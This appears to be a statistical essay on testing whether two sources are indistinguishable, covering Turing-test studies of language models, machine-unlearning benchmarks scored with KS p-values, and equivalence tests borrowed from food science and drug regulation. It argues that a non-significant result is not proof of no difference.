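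When a program wins significantly more than half its games, no control is needed to rule out guessing. Interrogators who tossed coins would have picked GPT-4.5 about 50% of the time, but they picked it 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen treat a win rate above 50% as a stronger hypothesis than a pass, and it is stronger evidence that a program can imitate people.

### How close LLaMA came to 50%

Among the undergraduates, LLaMA with the persona won 49 of 108 games. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because 45% is not significantly below 50%. They report a p-value of 0.08, but the counts give about 0.17 in a one-sided test. The confidence interval for the win rate is 36% to 55%, so the interrogators' true accuracy could have been from 45% to 64%. At 64% their d' would be 0.5, so these undergraduates may have been better at spotting LLaMA than the 2024 interrogators were at spotting GPT-4.

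The effective pass mark in this comparison was below 50%. By the same kind of test, LLaMA would have passed with 46 wins out of 108 (43%) and failed with 45. The mark drops further with fewer games. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 42% of its 76 games against people in the online group, which was also not significantly below chance. It would have clearly failed if it had won at the same rate over 254 games, the number GPT-4.5 played with its persona.

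LLaMA was picked over the real person 56% of the time overall, which looks like parity because it pools 45% among undergraduates with 65% among online workers. If the two groups had the same true rate, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in 400 such studies. The online workers picked LLaMA too often for it to count as indistinguishable from a person, and the undergraduates may have been slightly better than chance at identifying it.

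A third experiment gives better evidence of parity. It used only online workers and made every game last 15 minutes. LLaMA won 84 of 151 games, again 56%, with an interval of 48% to 63%. That interval still allows a true win rate well above 50%. To show that the rate is close to 50%, researchers would have to set an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference from 50% that they would still count as parity.

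### Fooling people and being indistinguishable from them

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games (185 of 254, with an interval of 67% to 78%). Jones and Bergen call this a pass, and most people would agree. But reversing all the interrogators' verdicts would have identified the machine 73% of the time. Measured by distance from 50%, GPT-4.5, at 23 points above, was almost as easy to tell from people as ELIZA, at 27 points below.

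The interrogators couldn't have used this rule, because nobody told them after each game whether they had been right. But the pattern was stable enough to be useful. GPT-4.5 won clearly more than half its games in both groups, and its successor, GPT-5, won 59% of 150 games when it replaced GPT-4.5 in the 15-minute experiment.

Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never do better than 50% at a Turing test, and that an experiment is faulty if its interrogators do worse than chance. They direct this objection at the two-party study, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 only 46% of the time. The objection fails there because interrogators accepted real people more often than GPT-4, and so did better than chance overall. It applies much better to the 73% result, but an experiment can be sound even if its interrogators are consistently wrong. Jones and Bergen explain that an interrogator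 compares each witness with an idea of how people behave, and a program can match that idea better than a real person does. For example, an interrogator who expects people to use slang will choose the witness who uses more of it.

Jones and Bergen also consider whether a machine that wins significantly more than 50% of games has failed to be indistinguishable from a person. They reply that two real people would not be equally convincing either. If one person won 73% of games against others, nobody would conclude that this person was a machine.

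That is a good answer to whether GPT-4.5 could be a person, but it doesn't mean GPT-4.5 was indistinguishable from the people in the study. Unlike the people, who varied, GPT-4.5 used the same persona in every game, so an observer who got to know the persona could learn to pick it out. Games between two people would show how much individuals' win rates vary, but every game in the study was between a person and a program. Jones and Bergen also suggest that people might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

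The word "pass" therefore covers two different claims. One is that the machine fools people, which requires only a high win rate. This is the claim that matters for fraud and impersonation, and a win rate of 73% is stronger evidence for it than 50%. It doesn't imply a particular threshold, because a fraud that fools 30% of its targets may be very successful. For this purpose, Turing's forecast is as reasonable a warning level as chance.

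The other claim is that people cannot tell the machine's conversation from a person's, which requires a win rate close to 50%, neither well above nor well below it. A researcher who wants to replace human participants with simulated ones needs something like this second claim to be true. If observers find the simulated participants more human than the real ones, the simulation has exaggerated something. GPT-4.5's results support the first claim and count against the second. Of the three-party results, LLaMA's 15-minute result best supports the second claim, though its interval still reaches 63%.

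### Tests that language models failed

Other three-party tests produced very different scores. Rahimov and colleagues describe one by Restrepo Echavarría, whose interrogators used WhatsApp for about seven minutes per test and identified ChatGPT-4 in 9 of 10 tests. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and their 37 games against GPT-4 Turbo lasted about 14 minutes on average. They conclude that GPT-4 Turbo did not pass and that earlier claims of a pass are doubtful. The table lists these and other three-party tests by length.

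| Test | Program | Length | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, persona | up to 5 minutes | 27% of 254 |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, persona | 5 minutes | 71% of 31 |
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | about 7 minutes | 90% of 10 |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | about 14 minutes on average | 97% of 37 |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 41% of 150 |
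| Jones and Bergen | LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 15 minutes | 44% of 151 |

Small samples are less of a problem for these failures than for the passes. Rahimov and colleagues think that ten tests are too few for a definite conclusion, and Giunti disputes Restrepo Echavarría's verdict that ChatGPT-4 fails. But interrogators were right in 9 of the 10 tests, which gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 98%, entirely above chance. If they had been right in only 5, the interval would have run from 24% to 76% and shown almost nothing.

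The models and their instructions explain the results at least as well as the length of the conversations does. Both tests with scores of 90% or more used versions of GPT-4, and GPT-4o with only a basic prompt lost 78% of its games in Jones and Bergen's study within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues' games lasted much longer than the four minutes or so of a typical game in Jones and Bergen's first two experiments, where interrogators were more accurate against LLaMA in longer games. But when Jones and Bergen fixed the length at 15 minutes, about the same as Temtsin and colleagues' average, LLaMA won as often as before.

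Rahimov and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the test by using one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two formats. In the simple format, participants chatted with one partner for two minutes, and 44% correctly said that it was an AI. In the enhanced format, participants chatted with a person and the model side by side for five minutes, after passing a short quiz on the instructions, and could earn a bonus for a correct answer. In this format, 71% were right. Rahimov and colleagues conclude that richer tests help people detect AI, which may well be true, but the two percentages don't measure the same thing. The partner in the simple format was always the model, so 44% is the share of participants who said "AI". Without conversations with people in that format, we can't tell how often participants would have said "AI" about a person.

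Recent models have also failed. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and several AI agents talked in groups, and the human judges correctly told people from agents 72% of the time. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's, which gave the judges an easy clue.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed that clue by telling their model, ChatGPT 5.2, to match the length of the human answer. They ran 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges correctly picked the person, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, and had decided in advance that the model would pass if the result did not differ significantly from chance, which it did not. Leaving out the undecided judges, the confidence interval for accuracy runs from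 about 35% to 68%, so the result is also compatible with judges being right two times out of three.

Judges gave a verdict and a reason after every question, so Segersven and Henttonen could compare how accurate judges were when they relied on different kinds of reasons. When judges relied on language, they were wrong more often than right, usually because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. When they asked about personal experience or probed for known weaknesses of language models, they were right more often than wrong, though the evidence for this is weaker. The two tendencies roughly cancelled out. A judge who had known to ignore the slang might have done better than chance against the same model.

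## Does failing to find a difference show that there is none?

The model passed the test in the Finnish study, but how much that means depends on how often the test would have failed an imitator that judges can tell from a person.

Suppose judges with a true accuracy of 60% do 50 two-alternative trials. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 32 correct answers, which guessers reach about 3% of the time. These judges reach it 34% of the time, so the imitator passes in the other 66% of studies. The table shows how often an imitator passes for different numbers of trials and true accuracies.

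| Trials | 50% (no difference) | 55% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 94% | 87% | 58% |
| 50 | 97% | 87% | 66% | 14% |
| 100 | 96% | 76% | 38% | 1% |
| 200 | 96% | 64% | 14% | under 1% |
| 500 | 95% | 28% | under 1% | under 1% |

Someone who treats a non-significant result as proof of no difference is making the mistake statisticians call "accepting the null hypothesis." They are considering only how often a perfect imitator would pass, and ignoring how often an imperfect one would. With 50 trials, a perfect imitator passes 97% of the time, but one that judges spot 60% of the time still passes about 67% of the time. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the study should put the chance of a perfect imitator at only 59% after a pass. With 200 trials, a pass would raise it to 87%.

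Researchers need about 155 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60%, and about 620 for 55%. However many trials they run, some differences will be too small to detect reliably.

### How a p-value became a score for forgetting

Researchers in machine unlearning have built this mistake into the way they score results. Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, called the forget set. A developer might want this when someone asks for their personal details to be deleted. Retraining the model from scratch without the forget set would work, but it takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to alter the existing model instead. They succeed if nobody can tell the altered model from a retrained one.

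Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created the *TOFU* benchmark for this. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained language models on all 4,000 pairs. The models could not have learned about these authors anywhere else. An unlearning method has to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (40, 200 or 400 questions).

For each question in the forget set, the benchmark compares how probable the model finds wrong and right answers:

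truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

Both probabilities are adjusted for the length of the answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and the wrong ones an average of 0.1, the ratio is 0.2, a sign that it retains information about the author. The right answer is reworded because training may have raised the probability of the original wording in particular.

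The unlearned and retrained models each produce one ratio per question, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the two sets. For every possible cut-off, the test calculates the share of each model's ratios below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of one model's ratios and 40% of the other's are below 0.8, the gap at that cut-off is 0.20. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution.

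Maini and colleagues measure "forget quality" with this p-value and interpret a high value as strong forgetting. They also compare it with the usual significance threshold of 0.05, which none of their four unlearning methods reached on the smallest forget set. Those failures are informative, because a difference detectable with only 40 questions must be large. Later researchers turned the threshold into a pass mark. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) calls p > 0.05 the benchmark's "indistinguishability threshold".

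### The same gap can pass with 40 questions and fail with 200

The largest gap that still passes depends on the number of questions. For each gap, the last column below shows how well an observer could guess which of the two models produced a single truth ratio, using the best cut-off.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Largest gap that passes | Observer's accuracy at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
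| 2 | 40 | 0.300 | 65% |
| 10 | 200 | 0.135 | 57% |
| 20 | 400 | 0.095 | 55% |

Turani and colleagues propose GUARD-IT, a method that changes the model's internal activations when a question resembles the forgotten material, steering the model away from the answer without changing its weights. They tested it on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With 40 questions, the p-values were 0.77 and 0.92, well above the pass mark, but with 200 questions they were 0.0014 and 0.0043, and both models failed.

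Turani and colleagues attribute the drop to larger forget sets being harder to unlearn and a larger sample giving the test more power. The p-value depends only on the gap and the number of questions, so we can work backwards from the p-values to find the gaps.

| Model | Questions | p-value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 40 | 0.77 | 0.150 |
| 1 billion parameters | 200 | 0.0014 | 0.190 |
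| 3 billion parameters | 40 | 0.92 | 0.125 |
| 3 billion parameters | 200 | 0.0043 | 0.175 |

The gaps grew only slightly, but the p-values fell by a factor of more than 200. The larger model's gap of 0.175 failed clearly with 200 questions, but with 40 its p-value would have been 0.58 and it would have passed easily. If the smaller model's gap had stayed at 0.150, the extra questions alone would have lowered its p-value to 0.022, a fail.

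Even the slight growth in the gaps may be noise. With 40 questions, a gap of 0.125 is compatible with a true gap of around 0.4. The test also assumes that the two sets of ratios are independent, but both models answer the same questions. This usually makes the gap smaller than it would be if the sets were independent, so the test is easier to pass.

A high p-value doesn't show that the model still works, either. The unlearning method PDU scored 0.58 on the 3-billion-parameter model with 40 questions, but Turani and colleagues exclude this result because the model produced largely incoherent text. TOFU therefore scores a model's usefulness separately.

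Other tests may detect a difference that the KS test misses. Turani and colleagues ran five attacks that try to distinguish forgotten examples from ones the model never saw. If the model had never seen either set, the attacks should have an AUROC of about 0.5. Before unlearning, their AUROC was almost 1. With GUARD-IT running, it fell to about 0.25 for four of the attacks, which an attacker can turn into 0.75 by reversing the answers. For the fifth, it fell only to 0.71.

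### A p-value does not measure distance

A p-value is not a reliable measure of how close a model is to the reference, because it may not rise steadily as the two become more alike. Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CLEAR*, a benchmark that adds generated faces to the same fictitious authors. They trained ten models on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of their data, and compared each model's truth ratios with those of the model trained on all of it. The KS p-value was the same at 10% and 20% and did not rise consistently between 60% and 80%, while two standard measures of the distance between distributions changed steadily.

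Dontsov and colleagues therefore replaced the p-value with one of these, the Jensen-Shannon distance, and subtracted it from 1 so that a perfect match scores 1. The score no longer depends directly on significance, but it is still unclear what score is good enough. In their main experiment, the model scored 0.85 before any unlearning, and none of the 11 unlearning methods scored higher. With a pass mark of 0.8, a model that had forgotten nothing would have passed. The untouched model is a useful positive control because it has to fail under any sensible pass mark.

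### When a legitimate model fails

In *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) still treat a non-significant result as ideal. They trained two models that match images with text. The "clean" model learned from about 400 million ordinary image-text pairs, and the "compromised" model also learned from 60,000 pairs that link invented people's faces to private details such as phone numbers. An unlearning method has to make the compromised model behave like the clean one on the private details without changing anything else. For every measure, they consider p ≥ 0.05 ideal and take it to mean that the method "has perfectly reached its target state".

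One of their checks shows the weakness of a small sample. To test whether the generated faces were a fair substitute for real ones, they compared 100 of each by how well the clean model matched them to captions such as "a photo of a person". A KS test gave p = 0.82, and they concluded that the two sets were statistically indistinguishable, while noting that the small sample limited the test's power. Any gap up to 0.19 between the two cumulative distributions would have passed. The choice of test matters too. The two sets of scores had the same average, but the real faces' scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.0175 against 0.0141. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a test that compares the spreads gives a p-value of about 0.03.

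The benchmark has the opposite problem, because its forget set contains about 30,000 pairs, enough to make very small differences significant. In the main comparison of nine unlearning methods on ten measures, only 2 of the 90 results were non-significant. Four methods' average scores for finding the right caption matched the clean model's to three decimal places, yet still differed from it significantly. The test compares results image by image, so these differences may be real, but it doesn't show that they are large enough to matter.

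Chance is also the wrong target for one of the measures, which is how well a simple classifier can use the model's scores to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. Guessing would give 50%, but the clean model gives 60%, probably because the invented names and places fit the people's apparent ethnicity. Several unlearning methods scored about 55%. That is better than the clean model if the target is chance, but the methods were meant to match the clean model, and they overshot it.

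With enough data, a test can reject even models retrained from scratch. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) trained an image classifier and tried several ways of making it forget ten images. Training is partly random, so each procedure produces a distribution of possible models, and they tested whether two such distributions were identical. Two of the models were retrained from scratch without the ten images, one with a different batch size (the number of examples the model processes at a time) and one with half as many training steps. Three of the four tests rejected both models every time.

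The tests correctly detected that the distributions differed, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the retrained models remembered something. The fourth test never rejected the model with the different batch size, but it also never rejected three of the four approximate unlearning methods, so it seems more likely to have low power than to distinguish remembered data from harmless differences in training. Ribero and colleagues suggest that the null hypothesis should cover every model that retraining could produce, whatever the training settings, but nobody yet has a practical test for that.

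### Estimating the size of the difference

One remedy is to estimate how different the models are. Under a common definition of unlearning, the probability of any set of outcomes under one procedure may be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the probabilities are identical. An ε of 0.1 lets them differ by about 10%.

An attacker who tries to tell unlearned models from retrained ones provides an estimate of ε. If FPR is the attacker's false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate (the share of real cases missed), then

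estimated ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)

With δ close to 0, an attacker who guesses is wrong 50% of the time in each direction, so ε is 0. An attacker who is wrong 40% of the time in each direction gives ε = 0.41. An attacker who flags 10% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained ones is only 54.5% accurate, but ε is 2.3 because unlearned models are ten times as likely to be flagged.

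*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that used this approach. Nearly 1,200 teams took a model that guesses ages from photographs and tried to make it forget some of the people in its training data. For each forgotten photograph, the organisers compared the outputs of 512 unlearned models with those of 512 retrained ones. They tried many simple attacks and kept the one that gave the largest ε, because a weak attack can fail even when unlearning is poor. An entry's score for a photograph halved with each increase of 0.5 in ε.

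Unlike the p-value, this method doesn't make it easier to pass with a small sample. Choosing the most successful of many attacks tends to exaggerate ε, especially when there are few models, so a small study is more likely to count against an unlearning method than in its favor. But a low estimate is not a guarantee, because the attacks used only the model's confidence in the correct answer, and a cleverer attacker might find a larger ε.

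The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. Maini and colleagues considered the contest's approach but rejected it because training hundreds of copies of a large language model would take too much compute. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that there is little reason to use approximate unlearning if checking an unlearned model takes more compute than retraining. They suggest that one thorough evaluation might be enough for many later uses of a method, if the method's performance carries over to new data.

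### Comparing two distances

Ribero and colleagues tried another remedy. They tested whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. This relative test needs no fixed value of ε. The table shows how often they rejected each procedure under a test of exact equality, a test that allowed ε = 0.1, and the relative test.

| Procedure | Exact equality | ε = 0.1 allowed | Relative test |
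|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning (removing some weights) | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening (weakening some weights) | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Training on random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining with half the steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining with a different batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

Allowing a small ε did not solve the problem, because the test rejected both retrained models more often than it rejected pruning. The relative test accepted both retrained models but rejected three of the four approximate methods. Ribero and colleagues used simple versions of these methods and warn against ranking them by these results.

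The relative test is easy to pass, since a model slightly more than halfway from the original to the retrained one would count as a success. Its null hypothesis is still that unlearning worked, so a study with too little data will again tend to pass everything. Reversing the hypotheses would fix this. The null hypothesis would then be that the unlearned model is at least as close to the original as to the retrained model, and only a significant result would count as success. Equivalence tests also reverse the hypotheses, but they use a fixed margin instead of the comparison with the original.

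## How can a test show that two things are close enough?

An equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that the two sources differ by at least a stated amount, whereas an ordinary significance test assumes no difference. Researchers fix this amount, called the equivalence margin, before they see the data, and any smaller difference counts as close enough. To show that the sources are this close, they have to collect enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis.

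### Two tests and one interval

Suppose the builder of a machine that writes like a person will accept a true accuracy for judges anywhere between 45% and 55%, a margin of five points either side of chance. The two null hypotheses are that judges are right 45% of the time or less and that they are right 55% of the time or more. The builder tests each at the 5% level and has to reject both. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST.

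If 520 of 1,000 judges identify the machine, their accuracy is 52%, with a standard error of

√(0.52 × 0.48/1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.58 points

The result is 4.4 standard errors above 45%, which easily rejects the first null hypothesis. It is 1.9 standard errors below 55%, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 and rejects the second. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value of the whole test, so the machine passes with p = 0.03.

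The builder can run both tests without doubling the risk of a false pass, because the true accuracy cannot be both below 45% and above 55%. At most one of the null hypotheses is therefore true, and the builder has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

A 90% confidence interval gives the same result. Its upper end is 1.645 standard errors above the observed accuracy, so it falls below 55% exactly when the observed accuracy is more than 1.645 standard errors below 55%, which is what the second test requires. The lower end matches the first test in the same way. The machine therefore passes if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The usual 95% interval would be stricter than necessary because it leaves out only 2.5% on each side.

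| Correct answers | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Inside 45–55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 of 100 | 43.8–60.2% | No | Unresolved |
| 520 of 1,000 | 49.4–54.6% | No | Yes |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 51.2–52.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 540 of 1,000 | 51.4–56.6% | Yes | Unresolved |
| 580 of 1,000 | 55.4–60.6% | Yes | No |

With 52 correct answers out of 100, the builder can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. With 5,200 out of 10,000, the builder can claim both, because judges can tell the sources apart, but not well enough to matter to the builder. With 540 out of 1,000, judges have some ability, but that ability could be above or below the limit.

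### How many trials it takes

If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of independent trials needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25/margin² ≈ 2.14/margin²

The 0.25 is the variance of a single coin toss. The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level. The 1.282 comes from the power. A perfect imitator can fail in either direction, so each direction is allowed only half of the 20% risk of failure.

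Showing equivalence within a margin of ten points takes about 214 trials, five points takes 857, and two points takes about 5,350. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. Showing equivalence takes about 40% more trials than detecting a difference of the same size, which takes about 155 trials for ten points.

Some studies are too small to pass an equivalence test, whatever their results. The 90% interval must fit inside the allowed range, which takes at least 68 trials for a margin of ten points and 271 for five. Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish imitation test had 33 decided games, so it could not have shown equivalence even at ten points. The best evidence of parity in Jones and Bergen's three-party tests is LLaMA's 84 wins in 151 games lasting 15 minutes each. Its 90% interval is 49% to 62%, which also fails at ten points because it extends above 60%.

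These figures assume a perfect imitator. If judges' true accuracy is 52%, it is only three points below an upper limit of 55%, and an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,700 trials instead of 857. Researchers who expect a slight difference should choose their number of trials accordingly.

### Planted bugs and real ones

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESSGYM*, used an equivalence test to check a benchmark for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. They had an AI agent plant bugs in real Java projects, then measured how well other agents could write tests that exposed the bugs. Planted bugs are a good substitute for real ones only if they look like mistakes programmers make.

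One study matched 700 planted bugs with 700 historical ones by project and by the size of the code change that introduced the bug. Two language models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw each pair of changes in both orders and picked the one they judged more realistic. GPT-5.6-Terra picked the historical change 51.64% of the time (90% interval 49.1% to 54.2%), and Claude picked it 52.14% of the time (49.6% to 54.6%). Both results passed because their intervals lay entirely within the allowed range of 45% to 55%.

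The intervals account for the fact that answers about the same bug tend to be correlated. If all 1,400 answers from each judge had been independent, the intervals would have extended about 2.2 points each way instead of about 2.5. The difference matters because the upper end of Claude's interval is only 0.4 points below the limit.

The judges also saw patches one at a time and said how likely each was to be planted. They were right 51.7% (interval 50.1% to 53.4%) and 52.1% (interval 50.5% to 53.7%) of the time. Both intervals are above 50% and within the margin, so the judges probably had a slight ability to spot planted patches, but it was too small to matter.

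For the positive control, Qi and colleagues took 100 pairs and added unnecessary helper functions, redundant wrappers or unnatural comments to the planted patch. They required each judge to pick the historical patch at least 80% of the time. The judges did so 92% and 84.5% of the time, which rules out guessing at everything. But the added clues were conspicuous. In a two-alternative test, accuracies of 92% and 84.5% correspond to a d' of 2.0 and 1.4, while the margin's upper limit of 55% corresponds to only 0.18. A control with a much smaller flaw, one that a good judge would catch perhaps 60% of the time, would show whether the test can detect differences near the margin.

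### A narrow pass for imitation students

*BEAGLE*, the study of imitation student work, set its margin in d' instead of accuracy, at ±0.3 (about 56% correct for a neutral judge). Its 71 raters had a d' of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.087, which passed the equivalence test (p = 0.038).

The 90% interval runs from just above 0 to about 0.29. It barely excludes zero, so the raters may well have had a little ability. It also barely fits within the margin, and the test would have failed with a limit of 0.28.

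The result also depends on treating the answers as independent. Each rater judged 12 traces, which are recordings of how a program developed as someone worked on it. The standard error of 0.087 matches the usual formula for 852 independent judgments, half of them of real work, so the analysis did not account for the same people making repeated judgments.

ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), the international standard for the triangle test used in food science, says that three answers from each of ten tasters count as 30 independent answers in a test for difference but not in a test for similarity. The null hypothesis of a difference test is that everyone is guessing, and one person's guesses are as independent as those of different people. In a similarity test, the null hypothesis is that a difference exists, and some people may be consistently better at detecting it than others.

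*BEAGLE* would have failed if its standard error had been about 9% larger. With 12 judgments per person, a correlation of just 0.02 in the correctness of each person's answers would be enough to cause this. Differences in skill between raters could easily produce a correlation that large. A rater's tendency to answer "real" would matter little, because it raises the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together. The judgments are also dependent because the real traces came from only 13 recorded sessions, so a few unusually easy or difficult sessions could shift the result.

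The raters saw only real work and *BEAGLE*'s imitations. The test had no positive control, such as traces from one of the study's cruder simulators, to show that these raters could have spotted a bad imitation.

### Reporting the smallest margin that would pass

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the smallest margin its data would satisfy instead of choosing one. The study altered language models' internal activations as they ran and asked them whether anything had changed. In sham runs, it asked the same question without altering anything. The main analysis used 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the AUROC was 0.5007.

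When the estimate is above chance, the upper limit is the harder one to satisfy, so

smallest margin = (AUROC − 0.5) + 1.645 × standard error

This comes to about 0.11 percentage points of AUROC at the 5% level. The data also support a margin of 0.15 points (p < 0.0001), but not one of 0.10 points (p = 0.081). Readers with their own view of how large a difference matters can compare it with these figures. The same method applied to *BEAGLE* gives a d' of 0.29.

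The sample-size formula for accuracy gives about 950,000 trials for a margin of 0.15 points. This study needed far fewer because the models hardly ever changed their answers. Qwen nearly always reported no change and Mistral nearly always reported a change, whether or not there had been one. Most pairs therefore contributed a difference of zero, and the AUROC of 0.5007 reflects a net surplus of only about 16 pairs.

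The tiny margin is solid evidence that these yes/no answers carried almost no information about the alteration, but conditions that are equivalent on one measure can still differ clearly on another. In a smaller set of runs, Qwen gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham run. Ranking the runs by confidence separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.647.

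The margin also doesn't account for scoring decisions. Some answers were unreadable, and the main analysis dropped the pairs that contained them, which gives a d' of 0.004. Counting unreadable answers as reports of no change gives −0.122, mainly because the models produced more unreadable answers after an alteration. The interval for this second figure is −0.134 to −0.109, far from 0.004. The paper points this out and reasonably argues that neither figure supports the idea that the models detected the change. However, the bound of 0.15 points applies only when the pairs with unreadable answers are dropped.

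The positive control, again a very easy case, was a copy of Qwen trained to report alterations. It was right about all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. The questions and scoring evidently worked, but a control with such a strong signal doesn't show how well they would detect a weak one.

### What a failed equivalence test means

Failing an equivalence test does not prove a difference. The null hypothesis is that the sources differ by at least the margin, and a failure to reject it may only mean that the study was too small. Treating that failure as proof of a difference means accepting the null hypothesis, which is the same mistake as treating a nonsignificant result in an ordinary difference test as proof of no difference.

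Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) make this mistake in a copyright study, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. They trained small Llama models on translated Dutch literature, then used an unlearning method to make them forget some of the books. A language model scored the output from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled the original passages in features such as plot and narrative voice. The equivalence margin was 0.1, about half a step on the underlying five-step scale.

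They report 18 equivalence tests on the books the models were supposed to keep, and all 18 failed. They write that "the tests reject the hypothesis that the two are practically indistinguishable". An equivalence test cannot reject that hypothesis, because it starts by assuming the opposite.

One of the 18 tests concerned world-building in English. The average score fell by 0.08 after unlearning, which is less than the margin, and the test gave p = 0.30. These figures imply a 90% interval from roughly −0.14 to −0.02. Some change probably occurred, but it could be larger or smaller than the amount Scharrenberg and Sun consider meaningful. The result for narrative voice in Dutch is similar, with a fall of 0.09 and p = 0.31.

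Researchers can show that a difference is larger than the margin only if its interval lies entirely outside the margin. In these tests, that corresponds to an equivalence p-value above 0.95. Only three of the 18 results qualify: exact copying in both languages and the overlap of word sequences in English. The other 15 are inconclusive.

The paper's text also describes the tests as comparing the unlearned models with the original models, which had not been trained on the books, but its table compares them with the models trained on the books. The conclusion that unlearning did not restore the original models is still plausible. On the books that the unlearned models were supposed to retain, the original English model scored an average of 0.30 for style, and the unlearned one scored above 0.8. A gap that large is direct evidence that the models differ, but the failed equivalence tests do not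 provide that evidence.

### How food and drug testers set their margins

A food manufacturer that replaces an ingredient usually hopes nobody will notice. ISO has a separate procedure for this, called testing for similarity. It defines products as similar when their perceptible differences are so small that people can use them interchangeably, and states that nobody can prove two products identical.

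For a triangle test, in which tasters look for the odd one out, the manufacturer first chooses the largest tolerable proportion of discriminators, meaning the share of tastings in which someone really detects the difference instead of guessing. Suppose it chooses 30%. Everyone else would still guess right a third of the time, so the accuracy at this limit is

0.30 + 0.70 × 1/3 = 53.3%

Christensen's null hypothesis for a similarity test is that accuracy is at or above the level expected when the largest tolerable proportion of tasters can tell the products apart. If that proportion is 30% and there are 60 tasters, his formula allows at most 25 correct answers. A result that low would occur less than 5% of the time if 30% of tasters really could tell the products apart, and about 93% of the time if the products were identical. Tolerating only 20% would lower the maximum to 21 correct answers,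 and identical products would then pass only about two-thirds of the time.

ISO requires at least 27 correct answers from 60 tasters to conclude, at the 5% level, that the products differ. With 26, the manufacturer could claim neither a difference nor similarity. ISO recommends about 60 tasters for a similarity test, compared with 24 to 30 for a difference test.

Difference tests and similarity tests guard against different mistakes. ISO uses α for the risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist and β for the risk of missing one that does. A similarity test has to keep β low, because missing a real difference puts a noticeably different product on the shelves. Equivalence testers control the same risk but call it α, because their null hypothesis is that the products differ, so missing a difference means wrongly rejecting the null.

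Like any score corrected for guessing, the tolerated proportion of discriminators is meaningful only for the test in which it is used. By Christensen's formulas, 30% in a triangle test corresponds to a d' of about 1.6. Tasters with that sensitivity would be right almost nine times out of ten if asked which of two samples was sweeter. An AI developer who borrowed the 30% figure from food science could therefore approve an imitation that most judges would spot in a direct comparison. Accuracy margins have the same problem, since five points above chance corresponds to a d' of 0.18 in a 2AFC test, 0.25 in a yes/no test with a neutral criterion and about 0.75 in a triangle test.

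Drug regulators use equivalence tests to decide whether a generic drug can replace the original. Volunteers take both drugs, and researchers measure how much of each reaches the bloodstream and its peak concentration there. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Because 0.80 is 1/1.25, the result is the same whichever drug is the numerator. A generic with an estimated ratio of 0.95 passes if the interval is 0.88 to 1.03 and fails if it is 0.78 to 1.16.

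The limits come from a medical judgment that, for most drugs, a difference of about 20% in exposure doesn't matter to patients. For drugs where a small change in dose can do harm, European regulators narrow the range to about 90% to 111%. These percentages don't apply to accuracy scores, but the margin for a score should also depend on what happens to the people who rely on the result.

### Natural variation and the cost of a mistake

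A margin can also be based on how much two genuine members of the same class differ. A test with a sensible margin should pass models retrained from scratch, which most of Ribero and colleagues' tests rejected. Researchers could retrain several models with different ordinary settings, measure how far apart they are, and require an unlearned model to be no further from them than they are from each other.

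The same approach works for human writing. Before testing simulated students, researchers could ask judges to tell apart the work of real students at two schools. If judges are right 54% of the time, requiring the simulation to stay within one point of chance makes little sense. Drug regulators similarly allow wider limits for certain drugs whose absorption varies a lot between doses in the same person.

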